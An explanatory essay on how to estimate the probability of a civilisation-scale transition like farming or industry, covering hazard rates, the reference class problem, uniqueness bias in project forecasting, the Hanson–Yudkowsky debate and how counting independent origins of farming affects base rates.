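# Estimating the probability of a civilisation-scale transition that has few or no precedents

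## What is being estimated, and why counting is hard

A civilisation-scale transition is a lasting change in how most of humanity lives or produces. The standard examples are the spread of farming, which began about 12,000 years ago, and the spread of industry, which began about 250 years ago. The question is how likely another transition of that size is within the next 100 years, and within the next 1,000. Economists, philosophers and forecasters have tried to estimate the probability of such a transition, but probabilities usually come from counting cases, and here there are hardly any to count.

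The economist Robin Hanson took up much the same question in a 2000 paper, and *A note on historical economic growth* reproduces his answer. He concluded that the world economy could change dramatically within a century if economic history is a series of growth modes (long periods in which world output grows at a roughly steady rate) and if the next shift between modes resembles earlier ones. This does not give the probability of such a change, and a reader may doubt either condition.

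### What would count

A change qualifies only if it reaches most of humanity, so a revolution in one country or one trade is too small. Farming easily qualifies. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson describes how a few of the roughly 4 million humans then alive settled down to farm, and how their communities grew so fast that they soon held most of the world's population.

The change also has to be deep, and Hanson measures depth by the speed of growth. By his figures, the human population doubled about every quarter of a million years under hunting and gathering, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, and world output now doubles about every 15. Those are accelerations of roughly 250-fold and 60-fold. Fire, writing and computers don't qualify, because none of them changed the basic growth rate of its era. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth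 from AI automation*, use a lower threshold. They ask whether automation could speed up growth by about an order of magnitude, and they too give the Industrial Revolution as their model. The same precedent can therefore stand for a tenfold or a sixtyfold acceleration, and a forecaster who requires sixtyfold is estimating the probability of a more extreme change. Growth is also only a proxy for depth, since a permanent worldwide collapse would change how most people live without speeding up growth.

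Finally, the change has to last, which only later generations can judge. Industry's 250 years are a short run next to farming's 12,000.

The dates used to calculate a rate of transitions are less certain than they look. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) puts our species in Africa more than 300,000 years ago, while *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies* (Larson, Piperno and colleagues, 2014) used 200,000. Dividing the same count of transitions by the age of the species therefore gives a rate a third lower than it did in 2014. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky allows the human past anything from 50,000 to about 5 million years, or 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on what "human" means.

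Farming has no clear starting date either. Larson and his co-authors place the beginnings of domestication 12,000 to 11,000 years ago, but wheat, barley and rice then took some 2,000 to 4,000 years to become plants that reliably keep their seeds on the stalk, a key sign of a domestic cereal. People were probably cultivating wild cereals even earlier, according to *Let’s go fishing*, an analysis of how small-scale societies get their food. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have not agreed on what the earliest steps looked like or how long they took. Industry is dated to 250 years ago, in the later eighteenth century, by convention.

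Hanson estimates that the switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries. At either pace, a transition that started tomorrow would still be incomplete in 100 years. The sensible reading of the 100-year question is therefore whether a transition will be clearly under way by then, while 1,000 years is long enough for one at the industrial pace to finish.

### Frequency and degree of belief

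"Probability" can mean a frequency, the share of cases in some class in which an event happens. This works well for births or coin tosses but badly for rare events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) illustrates the problem with a coin tossed exactly once, where the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, however fair the coin. In general, the frequency in *n* cases can only be a multiple of 1/*n*. Some frequentists avoid this problem by defining probability as the frequency that an imagined endless series of trials would approach. Richard von Mises, who held a view of this kind, accepted that the "probability of death" of a single person has no meaning, and he would presumably have thought the same about the probability of the next transition.

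The alternative is to treat a probability as a degree of belief. To believe something to degree 0.2 is, roughly, to regard 20 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it happens. This works even if the ticket could not pay out for 1,000 years, because only the price the person regards as fair matters. On this reading a unique event can have a probability, but almost any value is allowed. A person's degrees of belief have to be consistent with one another and change properly with new evidence, yet someone who starts at 1 per cent for a transition this millennium and someone who starts at 90 per cent can both meet those requirements.

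Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, find that nearly all scholars who study human extinction and civilisational collapse accept the degree-of-belief reading, since the frequency reading is of little use without the right kind of record. They also point out that Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does not supply the first probability. Where a suitable frequency exists, many scholars who accept the degree-of-belief reading use it as that first probability, so their estimates still start from a count.

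### Base rates, and the view from outside

Suppose that 25 of a town's 10,000 houses catch fire in an ordinary year. Someone who knows nothing about a house except that it stands in that town can start from 0.25 per cent. The town's houses are the reference class, meaning the set of cases with which one groups the case at hand, and 0.25 per cent is the base rate. If the house turns out to have a thatched roof, the estimate should rise. One could also switch to the class of thatched houses, provided the town has enough of them to count. (Every house belongs to many classes with different fire rates, and philosophers know the choice between them as the reference class problem.)

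Forecasters take the outside view when they start from a class of similar cases, and the inside view when they start from the details of the case itself. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrates the difference with a textbook that he and a team were writing for Israeli schools in the 1970s. After a year of good progress, he asked each member to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. The book took eight years. Although Fox had already known about those other teams, his own written guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's.

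In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) describe a general habit among decision makers of treating their problem as unique and neglecting the statistics of the past. Planners have since developed a standard procedure for using those statistics. *From Nobel Prize to project management* covers the procedure's first use in project management, for a tram line in Edinburgh, and includes cost data on transport projects spanning 70 years.

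The lesson does not carry straight over to civilisation. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast in his story a fluke, and his case for the method depends on the forecaster choosing the reference class properly. Fox could think of quite a few teams at the same stage of the same kind of task, but the past offers at most two civilisation-scale transitions, and those differ from each other about as much as either differs from the present. Somebody who insists that the next transition is unlike anything before it may therefore be right, though they may also be making the textbook team's mistake. The base rate is still worth having as an anchor, though it is a much weaker anchor here than it is for tram lines.

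### From a yearly hazard to a long horizon

The house-fire figure is a rate per year, and the running question is about centuries. The link is the hazard rate, *h*: the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If *h* is the same every year, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years is 1 − *h* multiplied by itself *T* times. For small *h* this is very close to exp(−*hT*), where exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The probability that the event happens at least once within *T* years is therefore

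1 − exp(−*hT*).

A radium atom is a clean case, because its hazard really is constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives its chance of decaying in a year as roughly 0.0004. Over 100 years, *hT* is 0.04 and the probability comes to 3.9 per cent. Over 1,000 years *hT* is 0.4, and the probability is 33 per cent. (Simply adding up the yearly chances would give 40 per cent, and over 10,000 years an impossible 400; the formula gives 98.)

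Nobody knows the hazard of a civilisation-scale transition nearly that accurately, and there is no reason to think it stays constant. The table starts from the radium figure and varies it, purely as an illustration.

| Yearly hazard | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004, constant | 0.40% | 3.9% | 33% |
| 0.0008, constant | 0.80% | 7.7% | 55% |
| 0.0004 at first, rising 0.5% a year | 0.41% | 5.1% | over 99.9% |
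| 0.0004 at first, falling 0.5% a year | 0.39% | 3.1% | 7.6% |

Getting *h* wrong by a factor of two shifts the ten-year answer by less than half a percentage point and the 1,000-year answer by 22 points. The long-range error is proportionally smaller, since probabilities cannot pass 100 per cent, but 22 points is enough to change plans. Drift in the hazard causes larger errors. When the hazard changes over time, the sum of all the yearly hazards replaces *hT*, and a drift of half a per cent a year, which no one could detect over a decade, separates "unlikely" from "practically certain" over a millennium. Drift is a real concern for transitions, because nearly 290,000 years of our species' history passed before farming began and then fewer than 12,000 before industry did, which is not what a constant yearly hazard would lead one to expect.

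Uncertainty about *h* makes a transition over a long period less likely than the average hazard implies. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to hazards of 0.0001 and 0.01. She could put the average hazard into the formula, or calculate the probability for each hazard and average the results. Over ten years the two methods give similar answers, 4.9 and 4.8 per cent. Over 1,000 years they give 99 and 55 per cent. The second method is correct, because there is an even chance that the hazard is the lower one, in which case 1,000 years would probably pass without a transition.

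Real ranges can be wider than that. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate, with 90 per cent confidence, that the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia lies between 0.001 and 7 per cent. If those rates held steady, the probability would be between 0.01 and about 50 per cent over ten years, and between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent over a hundred years.

### Never, once, and a few times

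Estimating an event's probability depends a good deal on whether it has never happened, has happened once, or has happened several times under different conditions. People often group all three cases together as "unprecedented".

Human extinction has never happened, so, as Rowe and Beard note, it has no relative frequency to start from. A long record without an event is still evidence against a high hazard. Karnofsky's everyday example is the prediction that college will be obsolete in ten years, which has to be weighed against the hundreds of years when college was not obsolete. Such a record cannot show that the hazard is above zero, though. For extinction, the record also needs careful interpretation, because nobody would be alive to observe one that included the event.

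In the usual account, industrialisation began once and then spread. This shows that such a transition is possible but says very little about its rate, because a single case is consistent with industry being either inevitable or a fluke. It also does not show that industrialisation could have started only once, since the first industrial region may have changed the world too quickly for any other to start independently.

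Larson and his co-authors count at least 11 regions, across the Old World and the New, where farming arose independently, though they admit that it is not always clear whether a region started independently or borrowed from its neighbours. The settings ranged from tropical forests to deserts and high mountains, and according to *Unravelling domestication*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, no single-cause explanation fits them all. An event that recurs in such different places probably does not depend on one local accident. But the 11 cases are a poor guide to a base rate, because they arose under different conditions and nearly all came after the end of the last ice age, which suggests that something made farming more likely everywhere at about the same time. They were also regional beginnings of a single transition for humanity as a whole, so it would be a mistake to count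 them as 11 transitions in an estimate for the whole world.

The next transition can fall under any of these headings, depending on how one describes it. A change unlike farming or industry has no precedent, a second industrial revolution has one, and "a large jump in the growth rate" has two. Brian Holtz, commenting on a forecasting model on the forum LessWrong, objected to that last description. He wrote that there have been "just two particular transitions in all of human history", and that calling them phase shifts tempts people to assume a law that will produce more. Ege Erdil replied that one cannot in general assume such a law, or that the present growth rate will continue for ever, and that any forecast needs some model. Both points seem right to me as far as they go, but Erdil's leaves open which model to trust.

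## What it means to say that no reference class exists

Choosing a model includes choosing which past events to count. Some people object that a civilisation-scale transition has no reference class, so there are no past events to count. This objection can mean several things, some of which still allow a useful estimate. Part of the difficulty also arises for hospital patients, so it isn't specific to rare events.

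### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn described the reference class problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis, must decide whether to go. Both frequencies can be correct, but he needs the frequency among English people with tuberculosis, which could be almost anything.

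In 1949 Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who took probabilities to be frequencies, proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Life insurers do roughly this. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, describe an insurer that wants the probability that a customer called Alice will die within a year. A class of people identical to Alice in every way would be empty, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her in age, weight or health. Each way of widening the class gives a different death rate.

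Roth and Tolbert also retell a puzzle in which the rule gives no answer. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only 10 of them pay. Nine of the 10 boy scouts present paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99 per cent if one counts the whole crowd, 10 per cent if one counts scouts and 33 per cent if one counts Canadians. Neither of the two smaller classes contains the other, and the class of Canadian scouts consists of Alfred. (Strictly, these figures imply that Alfred paid, since otherwise there would be 11 payers. With a few more payers in the crowd the puzzle stands.)

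Reichenbach's rule fails sooner for a singular event. Narrow descriptions of the next transition have two precedents at most, too few for the reliable statistics the rule requires. "An important invention" fits hundreds of cases, but hardly any of them changed how most of humanity lives, so their frequency doesn't measure how often such transitions happen. The rule assumes that some class between these extremes has plenty of relevant members, and no such class exists for this transition.

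The philosopher Wesley Salmon set a stricter condition, that no further division of the class would change the frequency. Roth and Tolbert point out that no finite body of data can confirm that a class meets it. A class with only two members can hardly be divided at all.

### Changing the definition of probability

This is a problem for people who define probability as frequency, and the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that most of the alternative definitions have their own version of it.

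The classical interpretation defines probability as a share of equally possible cases, so the probability depends on how one lists the cases. If the list for the next 1,000 years is "transition" and "no transition", the probability of a transition is a half. If it is "faster growth", "permanent collapse" and "neither", the probability is two thirds, because the first two would both be transitions. The logical interpretation treats probability as the support that evidence lends to a hypothesis, and that support varies with the evidence one includes and the language one states it in. The propensity interpretation treats probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so the probability depends on which set-up one chooses. For example, farming societies in general may have had a much weaker tendency to industrialise than Britain had in 1750.

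A person can hold a degree of belief without consulting any reference class, and Hájek accepts that a subjectivist who requires only consistency avoids the reference class problem. However, he calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why a probability should guide anyone's reasoning or decisions. A subjectivist who also requires beliefs to match known frequencies has a more useful theory, but must again choose a class. Devanesan (2023) makes a related objection about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. Doctors who interpret a probability as a degree of belief about one patient still have to decide which objective considerations matter.

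Hájek divides the problem in two. The metaphysical problem is that an event seems to have no single probability, only one for each way of classifying it. He thinks this goes away once we accept that a probability always relates two things. Textbooks usually start with the plain probability of *A* and define the conditional probability, the probability of *A* given *B*, as

P(*A* | *B*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*B*).

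Hájek would instead start with conditional probability. On this view, the probability of a transition depends on what it is conditional on, just as the distance to London depends on where it is measured from. John Smith's chance of benefiting from living in Madeira is 10 per cent given that he is English and 90 per cent given that he is consumptive. These figures don't conflict, because they are conditional on different facts about him.

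He still has to decide whether to sail, though. The epistemological problem is which of the many conditional probabilities a person should act on. Hájek concedes that his proposal doesn't solve this problem, which is the one that matters for forecasting. "Given two transitions in 300,000 years" and "given one transition in the last 300 years" both correctly describe the record, but they suggest very different hazards.

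### Probabilities as the output of a method

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, treats the choice of reference class as part of what a probability is. In his account, every probability comes from a prediction method in which someone reduces the situation to a few features and a model turns those features into a number. His example is Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87 per cent risk of breast cancer. They presumably reduced her to a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up the figure for such women. Other doctors might have used other features. Höltgen thinks the same of casino odds, which treat the device as fair and ignore its other details. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a machine that used more of these details and predicted roulette better than the standard odds do.

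If he is right, nobody has failed to find the correct reference class for a transition, because there was never a correct one to find. There are only better and worse methods. But Höltgen also has to say what makes a method good, and his answer is of little help with a one-off. Forecasts *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ for *n* events are calibrated if

*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ = the number of those events that happen.

Ten forecasts of 30 per cent are calibrated if three of the ten events occur. For a single forecast, the observed frequency is either 0 or 1, so any forecast in between fails, however sensible it was. To judge a forecast of a transition by this standard, we have to pool it with other forecasts from the same method, and choosing the pool is much like choosing a reference class. Höltgen adds that calibration is useful only over events that the forecaster cares about equally. Few events matter as much as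 a change in how most of humanity lives, so few forecasts would belong in the pool.

Roth and Tolbert show that two good models cannot go on disagreeing widely about large numbers of people. Suppose two hospital models have equally good records, but for a certain 1,000 patients one predicts a 30 per cent chance of readmission and the other 10 per cent. Those patients form a reference class of their own. Once the hospital has counted how many came back, it can see that at least one model is wrong, and that model's makers can correct it. But two forecasters who give 30 and 10 per cent for a transition this century disagree about a single case, and either outcome is compatible with both figures.

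### Three complaints

The claim that the next transition has no reference class is sensible if it means that every class wide enough to include other events is too wide to be informative. Taken literally, the claim is false of almost any event, because a broad enough description will also fit others. When every class is too wide, there is no frequency to start from, and the estimate has to come from an understanding of causes or from a comparison with something better known that is clearly more or less likely.

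The complaint may instead be that there are too many classes and no reason to prefer one. Then the forecaster has several estimates, and the first thing to look at is how far apart they are. If every plausible class puts a transition this century between 5 and 10 per cent, the choice hardly matters. If they range from 0 to 50, a forecaster who reports a single figure is mostly reporting which class she picked. (She might average over the classes, though that needs a weight for each.)

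Or the class may have members that nobody has shown to be alike in the ways that matter. Holtz raised this kind of objection to calling farming and industry phase shifts. A base rate from such a class is still usable, but it is conditional on the members being alike. A forecaster who thinks there is an even chance of that should give the base rate half the weight in her estimate and take the other half from another source. Historians can do more about this complaint than about the others, since they can investigate whether the two transitions had causes in common.

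### How often "unique" turns out to be wrong

Researchers who have checked claims of uniqueness have usually found them wrong. Much of the evidence comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher who studies large projects. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) defines uniqueness bias as the tendency to see one's project as more singular than it is. A high-speed railway can seem unique in California, which has never built one, but other places have built dozens.

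In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) asked the managers of 219 IT projects how far they agreed, from one to ten, that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. The estimated risk of an extreme overrun, 76 per cent or more, was 1 per cent for projects rated one and 37 per cent for those rated ten. The team found no significant link between the ratings and delays. They acknowledge that they cannot statistically rule out that managers came to think of a project as unique because it had gone badly. Their magazine article on the same study, *The Uniqueness Trap*, is less careful and calls the bias the cause of the overruns.

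The team searched 6,219 other projects for precedents for the 59 that scored seven or higher for uniqueness. They found a similar earlier project, in the same organisation or the same industry, for all 59. One manager had given full marks to the installation of a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic, although his company was already running the package in nearly 1,000 other places.

Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting, which planners first used for the Edinburgh tram. To estimate the chance that a project will run 10 per cent over budget, they look up how often comparable projects did. They don't need to know why because, as Flyvbjerg explains, the final costs of the earlier projects already reflect whatever went wrong, including problems that no planner could have listed in advance. The projects need only be statistically similar, meaning that their outcomes follow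 much the same distribution, and planners can test this. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, compared IT projects with 22 other types and found that IT carries a cost risk of its own, so planners of IT projects should not use the figures for bridges.

The 59 out of 59 result is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a civilisation-scale transition is unique. But all 59 were IT projects in organisations, a field with thousands of precedents, and using them to dismiss a claim about world history assumes that the claim belongs in the same class. The study also covers only completed projects, so its data can show how far a project overran once somebody had decided to build it, but they give no frequency for an event that nobody plans and that may never happen.

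Statistical similarity doesn't help either, because two cases are too few to establish a distribution. Suppose a third transition is far faster than the transitions to farming and industry. If all three were random draws from the same distribution, the newest would still be the fastest one time in three. The same result would need at least 19 earlier cases to reach the usual one-in-twenty threshold for statistical evidence. With only two, a ranking test could not show that the new case was different, so passing the test would not be evidence that it was similar.

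Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management*, accepts that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that choosing a class is harder when the technology is new. He and his colleagues also accept that the outside view would be impossible for a truly unique project, but they doubt that such projects exist. They cite NASA's leaders, who said that hundreds of earlier spaceflights had already supplied the basic knowledge for the Apollo moon programme, and so rejected the idea that it was exceptional. Yet the same leaders raised their engineers' cost estimate from $13 billion to $20 billion to allow for the unknown, and they had no earlier moon landings on which to base that allowance.

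Flyvbjerg's best example of working without a proper reference class comes from Sweden. In 2004 an official there had to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power plants, which no country had done as a planned programme. Flyvbjerg told him he couldn't help. The official then noticed that his consultants had given the job a lower cost risk than Flyvbjerg had found for ordinary roads and railways, which made no sense. He proposed using the transport figures as a minimum, and this became national policy. His solution depended on a strong reason to think that dismantling reactors was riskier than building roads. A forecaster of transitions would need an equally strong reason to think the next one more or less likely than some event whose frequency we know.

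### Reference class tennis

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, have argued over which reference class a future growth transition belongs to, using the example of an AI system that repeatedly improves its own design. Yudkowsky (2010) quotes Hanson's case in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* before arguing against it, and Hanson replies in the comments.

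Hanson's first premise is historical: faster growth modes have replaced slower ones only rarely and with little warning. Here he counts perhaps four such changes, adding animal brains (about 600 million years ago) and humans (about 2 million) to farming and industry. The second premise is psychological. Outside views work better than inside views, but people resist them because they like to show off what they know, and so they find reasons why the present case is an exception. He concludes that we should expect excuses for treating the next transition as an exception too, and keep "a wary open mind" about them. (He also extrapolates how fast the economy would then grow.)

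Yudkowsky objects first to the choice of class. A LessWrong contributor called taw had grouped self-improving AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he alleged had never come true. Yudkowsky says he could just as well group it with the origin of life and the point at which human design joined evolution as a source of new things. Judging by that class, people who expect business as usual would end up looking absurdly cautious. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class all along. He calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis" and would rather not take part in it.

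Yudkowsky then turns to the evidence that outside views work better, much of which comes from tasks like homework. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they had with earlier essays. A forecaster of such tasks has many past cases, which resemble the new one about as much as they resemble each other. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing balls from a single barrel. Animal brains, farming and industry did not come from one barrel in any obvious sense, so the method's success with essays is no reason to trust it here. He prefers to reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

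Hanson protests that he never meant to end the discussion and had answered Yudkowsky's arguments at length elsewhere. His better reply is that inside and outside views are the ends of a continuum. Every forecast groups things under some abstraction, and should be judged by how well grounded that abstraction is. Outside views tend to use surface features that many people have found useful, while inside views use deeper features and longer chains of inference. "Intelligence" and "self-improving" are abstractions too, and Hanson asks what they leave out and how well other people have done when relying on them.

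Yudkowsky's answer is to list the events without labels such as "transition" and ask how much the invention of farming implies about a machine that redesigns itself. He thinks it implies very little. He adds that in cases like this people usually pick the class that supports what they already believe, and that calling the result an outside view hides this choice.

Yudkowsky seems right that the experiments give no grounds for preferring farming to the origin of life as a precedent. Hanson seems right that reasoning about causes doesn't avoid the difficulty, since a causal account of an unprecedented machine also relies on concepts that nobody has tested on such machines. Each objects that the other's concepts assume an unproven similarity.

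Taw's class doesn't compete with Hanson's. Taw asks how often people who foretold a new world were right, whereas Hanson asks how often growth changed pace. In Hájek's terms, these are probabilities conditional on different things, and both can be correct. Failed prophecies are a reason to give little weight to the mere fact that someone predicts a transition, but not to put the chance of one below what the dates of past transitions suggest. If those transitions came with little warning, every prophecy could have failed and the transitions would still have happened.

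## How the level of detail changes the number of past cases

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which past events resemble the next transition. Forecasters who agree on that can still count different numbers of cases, because the count depends on how much detail they use to describe events.

The number of past cases depends on the size of the places being counted and how narrowly the outcome is defined. A historian can ask whether something happened in the world, in a region, or in a polity (a community with its own government, such as a city-state). Using smaller places usually raises the count, since the same thing can begin in many of them. The outcome can be as broad as "a transition", narrower, such as "a rise in the growth rate", or limited to one machine, such as "the steam engine". Narrower outcomes usually lower the count, sometimes to zero. If the next transition comes from a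 technology that nobody has invented yet, defining the outcome by that technology leaves no past cases.

### One origin of farming, or eleven

Farming was one transition for the world as a whole, but Larson and colleagues count at least 11 regional origins and mention several more that other researchers have proposed. The count has grown as researchers have found more evidence. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) listed seven well-understood centres and two controversial ones, highland New Guinea and Amazonia, in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene*. They expected some additions but thought the list unlikely to double.

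The count also depends on where one draws the boundaries. According to *Unravelling domestication*, two kinds of millet in northern China were adapting to life in human settlements by 6,500 years ago, and rice in central China began to do the same about 500 years later. That is one case if the unit is China and two if the unit is a river basin. A finer count may be impossible. Larson and his co-authors think that people probably took up some crops more than once within a single region, and that the plants later interbred, which makes the episodes hard to separate using genes or buried seeds.

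Changing the definition of the outcome also changes the number of past cases. If the event is "people domesticate a species" instead of "people take up farming", then the domestication of dogs, which were living with hunters before the ice age ended, also counts.

### States and writing

Archaeologists usually name six regions where states formed without an older state to copy: Mesopotamia, Egypt, the Indus valley, China, Mesoamerica and the Andes. Some doubt the Indus case, because its cities have no obvious palaces or royal tombs. Others would add Hawaii, where chiefs ruled whole islands before Europeans arrived.

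The list for writing is shorter. Most scholars accept that people invented it separately in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica. Egypt is a possible fourth case, but its writing appeared at about the same time as Mesopotamia's, and the two regions were in contact. The Indus signs and the Easter Island script are also possible cases, but nobody has deciphered either. The Indus signs may not record a language, and the Easter Island script may date from after the islanders first saw Europeans write. The count therefore ranges from three to six.

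The table converts some of these counts into probabilities, using 11 centres of farming, six early states and three inventions of writing. Each row divides the count by the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, then applies the hazard formula to the resulting rate. A different period would change every figure, but all rows use the same one, so only the level of detail varies.

| What one counts | Past cases | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
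|---|---|---|---|
| The worldwide shift to farming | 1 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Civilisation-scale transitions | 2 | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Regional starts of farming, plus industry | 12 | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| Regional starts of farming, states or writing, plus industry | 21 | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| A transition based on a technology not yet invented | 0 | no rate | no rate |

The 1,000-year figure rises about twentyfold between the first row and the fourth, although the history is the same, because the rows give the chances of different events. The fourth gives the chance of a new beginning in at least one region, and most regional beginnings did not change how most of humanity lived. When the Mesoamericans invented writing, nothing changed in Europe. So 6.8 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of a civilisation-scale transition. The finer count could still be evidence of how readily such changes begin, if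 the cases are independent.

### Galton's problem

Two cases are independent if knowing that one happened gives no information about whether the other did. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs among some 350 peoples to the Anthropological Institute. Francis Galton asked how many of those peoples were really separate cases. Some might have copied a custom from their neighbours or inherited it from common ancestors. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

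The Cherokee script from the 1820s shows how easy it is to miss copying. Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who couldn't read English, devised it after seeing that white settlers communicated through marks on paper. He chose the sounds for the signs himself, but he got the idea of writing from the settlers. An archaeologist who found only the texts might well count the script as another independent invention.

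Richerson and his co-authors treat their seven well-understood farming centres as independent because each began with its own plants and none seems to have had farming neighbours when it started. In eastern North America, people were growing sunflowers, goosefoot, marsh elder and a local squash about 6,000 years ago, some 4,000 years before maize reached them from Mesoamerica. This is good evidence that they did not borrow their first crops, but weaker evidence that they did not borrow the idea of farming.

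Common ancestry is harder to rule out. In *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, Richerson and Boyd argue that over several hundred thousand years, before large societies existed, humans evolved the capacity to build up culture. If so, the founders of every early state and every centre of farming inherited the same capacity, whether or not they ever met. Early states also depended on earlier farming, so the fourth row of the table, which adds the two lists together, partly counts the same success twice.

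### A shared climate

Cases can also depend on one another without copying or inheritance if they share a cause, as when one drought ruins a dozen farms. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger propose that climate was a shared cause of the origins of farming. In their account, the climate of the last ice age made farming impossible, and the Holocene, the warm period that began 11,600 years ago, made it possible in many regions at once.

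They start with climate records. Greenland ice cores show that temperatures often swung sharply within decades during the ice age, but have been much steadier in the Holocene. Off California, sea temperatures varied by about 8°C before 18,000 years ago and by about 2°C in the Holocene. The ice-age air also held less carbon dioxide, about 190 parts per million compared with 250 at the start of the Holocene, which slowed plant growth. Even today, bad weather destroys about a tenth of a country's crops. They suggest that the kinds of floods and droughts that now occur once a century might have occurred once a decade during the ice age.

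Even in the Near East, where the transition was fast, people took about 4,000 years to get from ordinary hunting and gathering to settled farming villages. If the climate changed drastically every few centuries, nobody had time to finish the transition. A group might learn to live on one promising grass and then find that it no longer grew there.

A popular alternative explanation is that population grew slowly until people had to farm. Richerson and colleagues test this with the standard logistic model, in which growth slows as numbers approach what the land can feed. Starting at 1 per cent of that limit and growing by at most 1 per cent a year, a population reaches 99 per cent of the limit in about 920 years. People with modern abilities had been around for some 30,000 years before the Holocene, so if crowding alone were enough to make people farm, they should have started much earlier.

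The Levant also provides something close to a natural experiment. The Natufians settled in villages there and harvested wild wheat and barley during a warm spell near the end of the ice age. When the cold returned for about 1,300 years, they went back to a mobile life. Later peoples domesticated the same plants once the climate had steadied.

The climate explanation is weakest on timing. Larson and his co-authors find two clusters of domestication, one 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and another 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. The second began thousands of years after the climate improved. Richerson and his colleagues reply that a good climate only permits farming, and that competition then drives its spread, because farmers can feed more people from the same land and so displace their neighbours. This may happen quickly or slowly, which is why they call farming compulsory only "in the long run". But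 that reply is consistent with almost any date, and even with California and Australia, where farming had not begun when Europeans conquered them. Few archaeologists deny that climate played a significant part, and economists are still working on the details. *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, a later paper, emphasises the seasons.

### What a dozen correlated cases are worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of dependence. Suppose that *n* observations are all correlated with one another to the same degree *ρ*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always turn out alike. For estimating a frequency, they are worth only

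*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent observations. With 12 regions and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to 5.7. With a correlation of 0.5 it comes to 1.8, and with 0.9 to 1.1. More regions hardly help, since the result can never exceed 1/*ρ*: at a correlation of 0.5, a thousand regions are worth fewer than two independent ones.

No one can measure *ρ* for the origins of farming, and its value depends on the question. If the question is how often the world becomes suitable for farming, the regions are almost perfectly correlated, because they all went through the same Holocene. Richerson and his colleagues think that people in the previous warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago, were probably not yet capable of farming. On that view, the sample size is one, because people capable of farming have had only one lasting opportunity to start.

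For estimating how likely farming was to begin once people had that opportunity, the regions are much closer to separate cases, because they had different plants and neighbours and started farming thousands of years apart. Counting them separately therefore adds evidence. If each of 11 regions had only a 30 per cent chance of developing farming during the Holocene, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.7¹¹, or 98 per cent. Farming could therefore have been nearly certain to begin somewhere even if it depended on luck in each region.

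A forecast of the next transition has the same two parts:

P(transition) = P(conditions allow it) × P(transition | conditions allow it).

The history of farming can support a high value for the second factor, the chance of a transition once the right conditions exist, but only if the next transition could also start in many places. It doesn't help estimate the first factor, the chance that those conditions will exist. A forecaster who gives a 5 per cent chance that they will exist at some point this century can't give the transition more than a 5 per cent chance in that time, however many times people invented farming. If she thinks the conditions already exist, the dozen cases matter much more. She would then disagree with other forecasters mostly about present conditions, and a longer list of ancient farming villages would not settle that disagreement.

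### How the wording moves an estimate

The level of detail also affects people who estimate a probability without counting past cases. For example, someone who hasn't seen a town's forecast could be asked how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, or how likely it is that the hottest day next week will be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will or won't be hotter, and the second suggests seven. Psychologists call this partition dependence, meaning that people's probability judgments shift with how a question divides up the outcomes.

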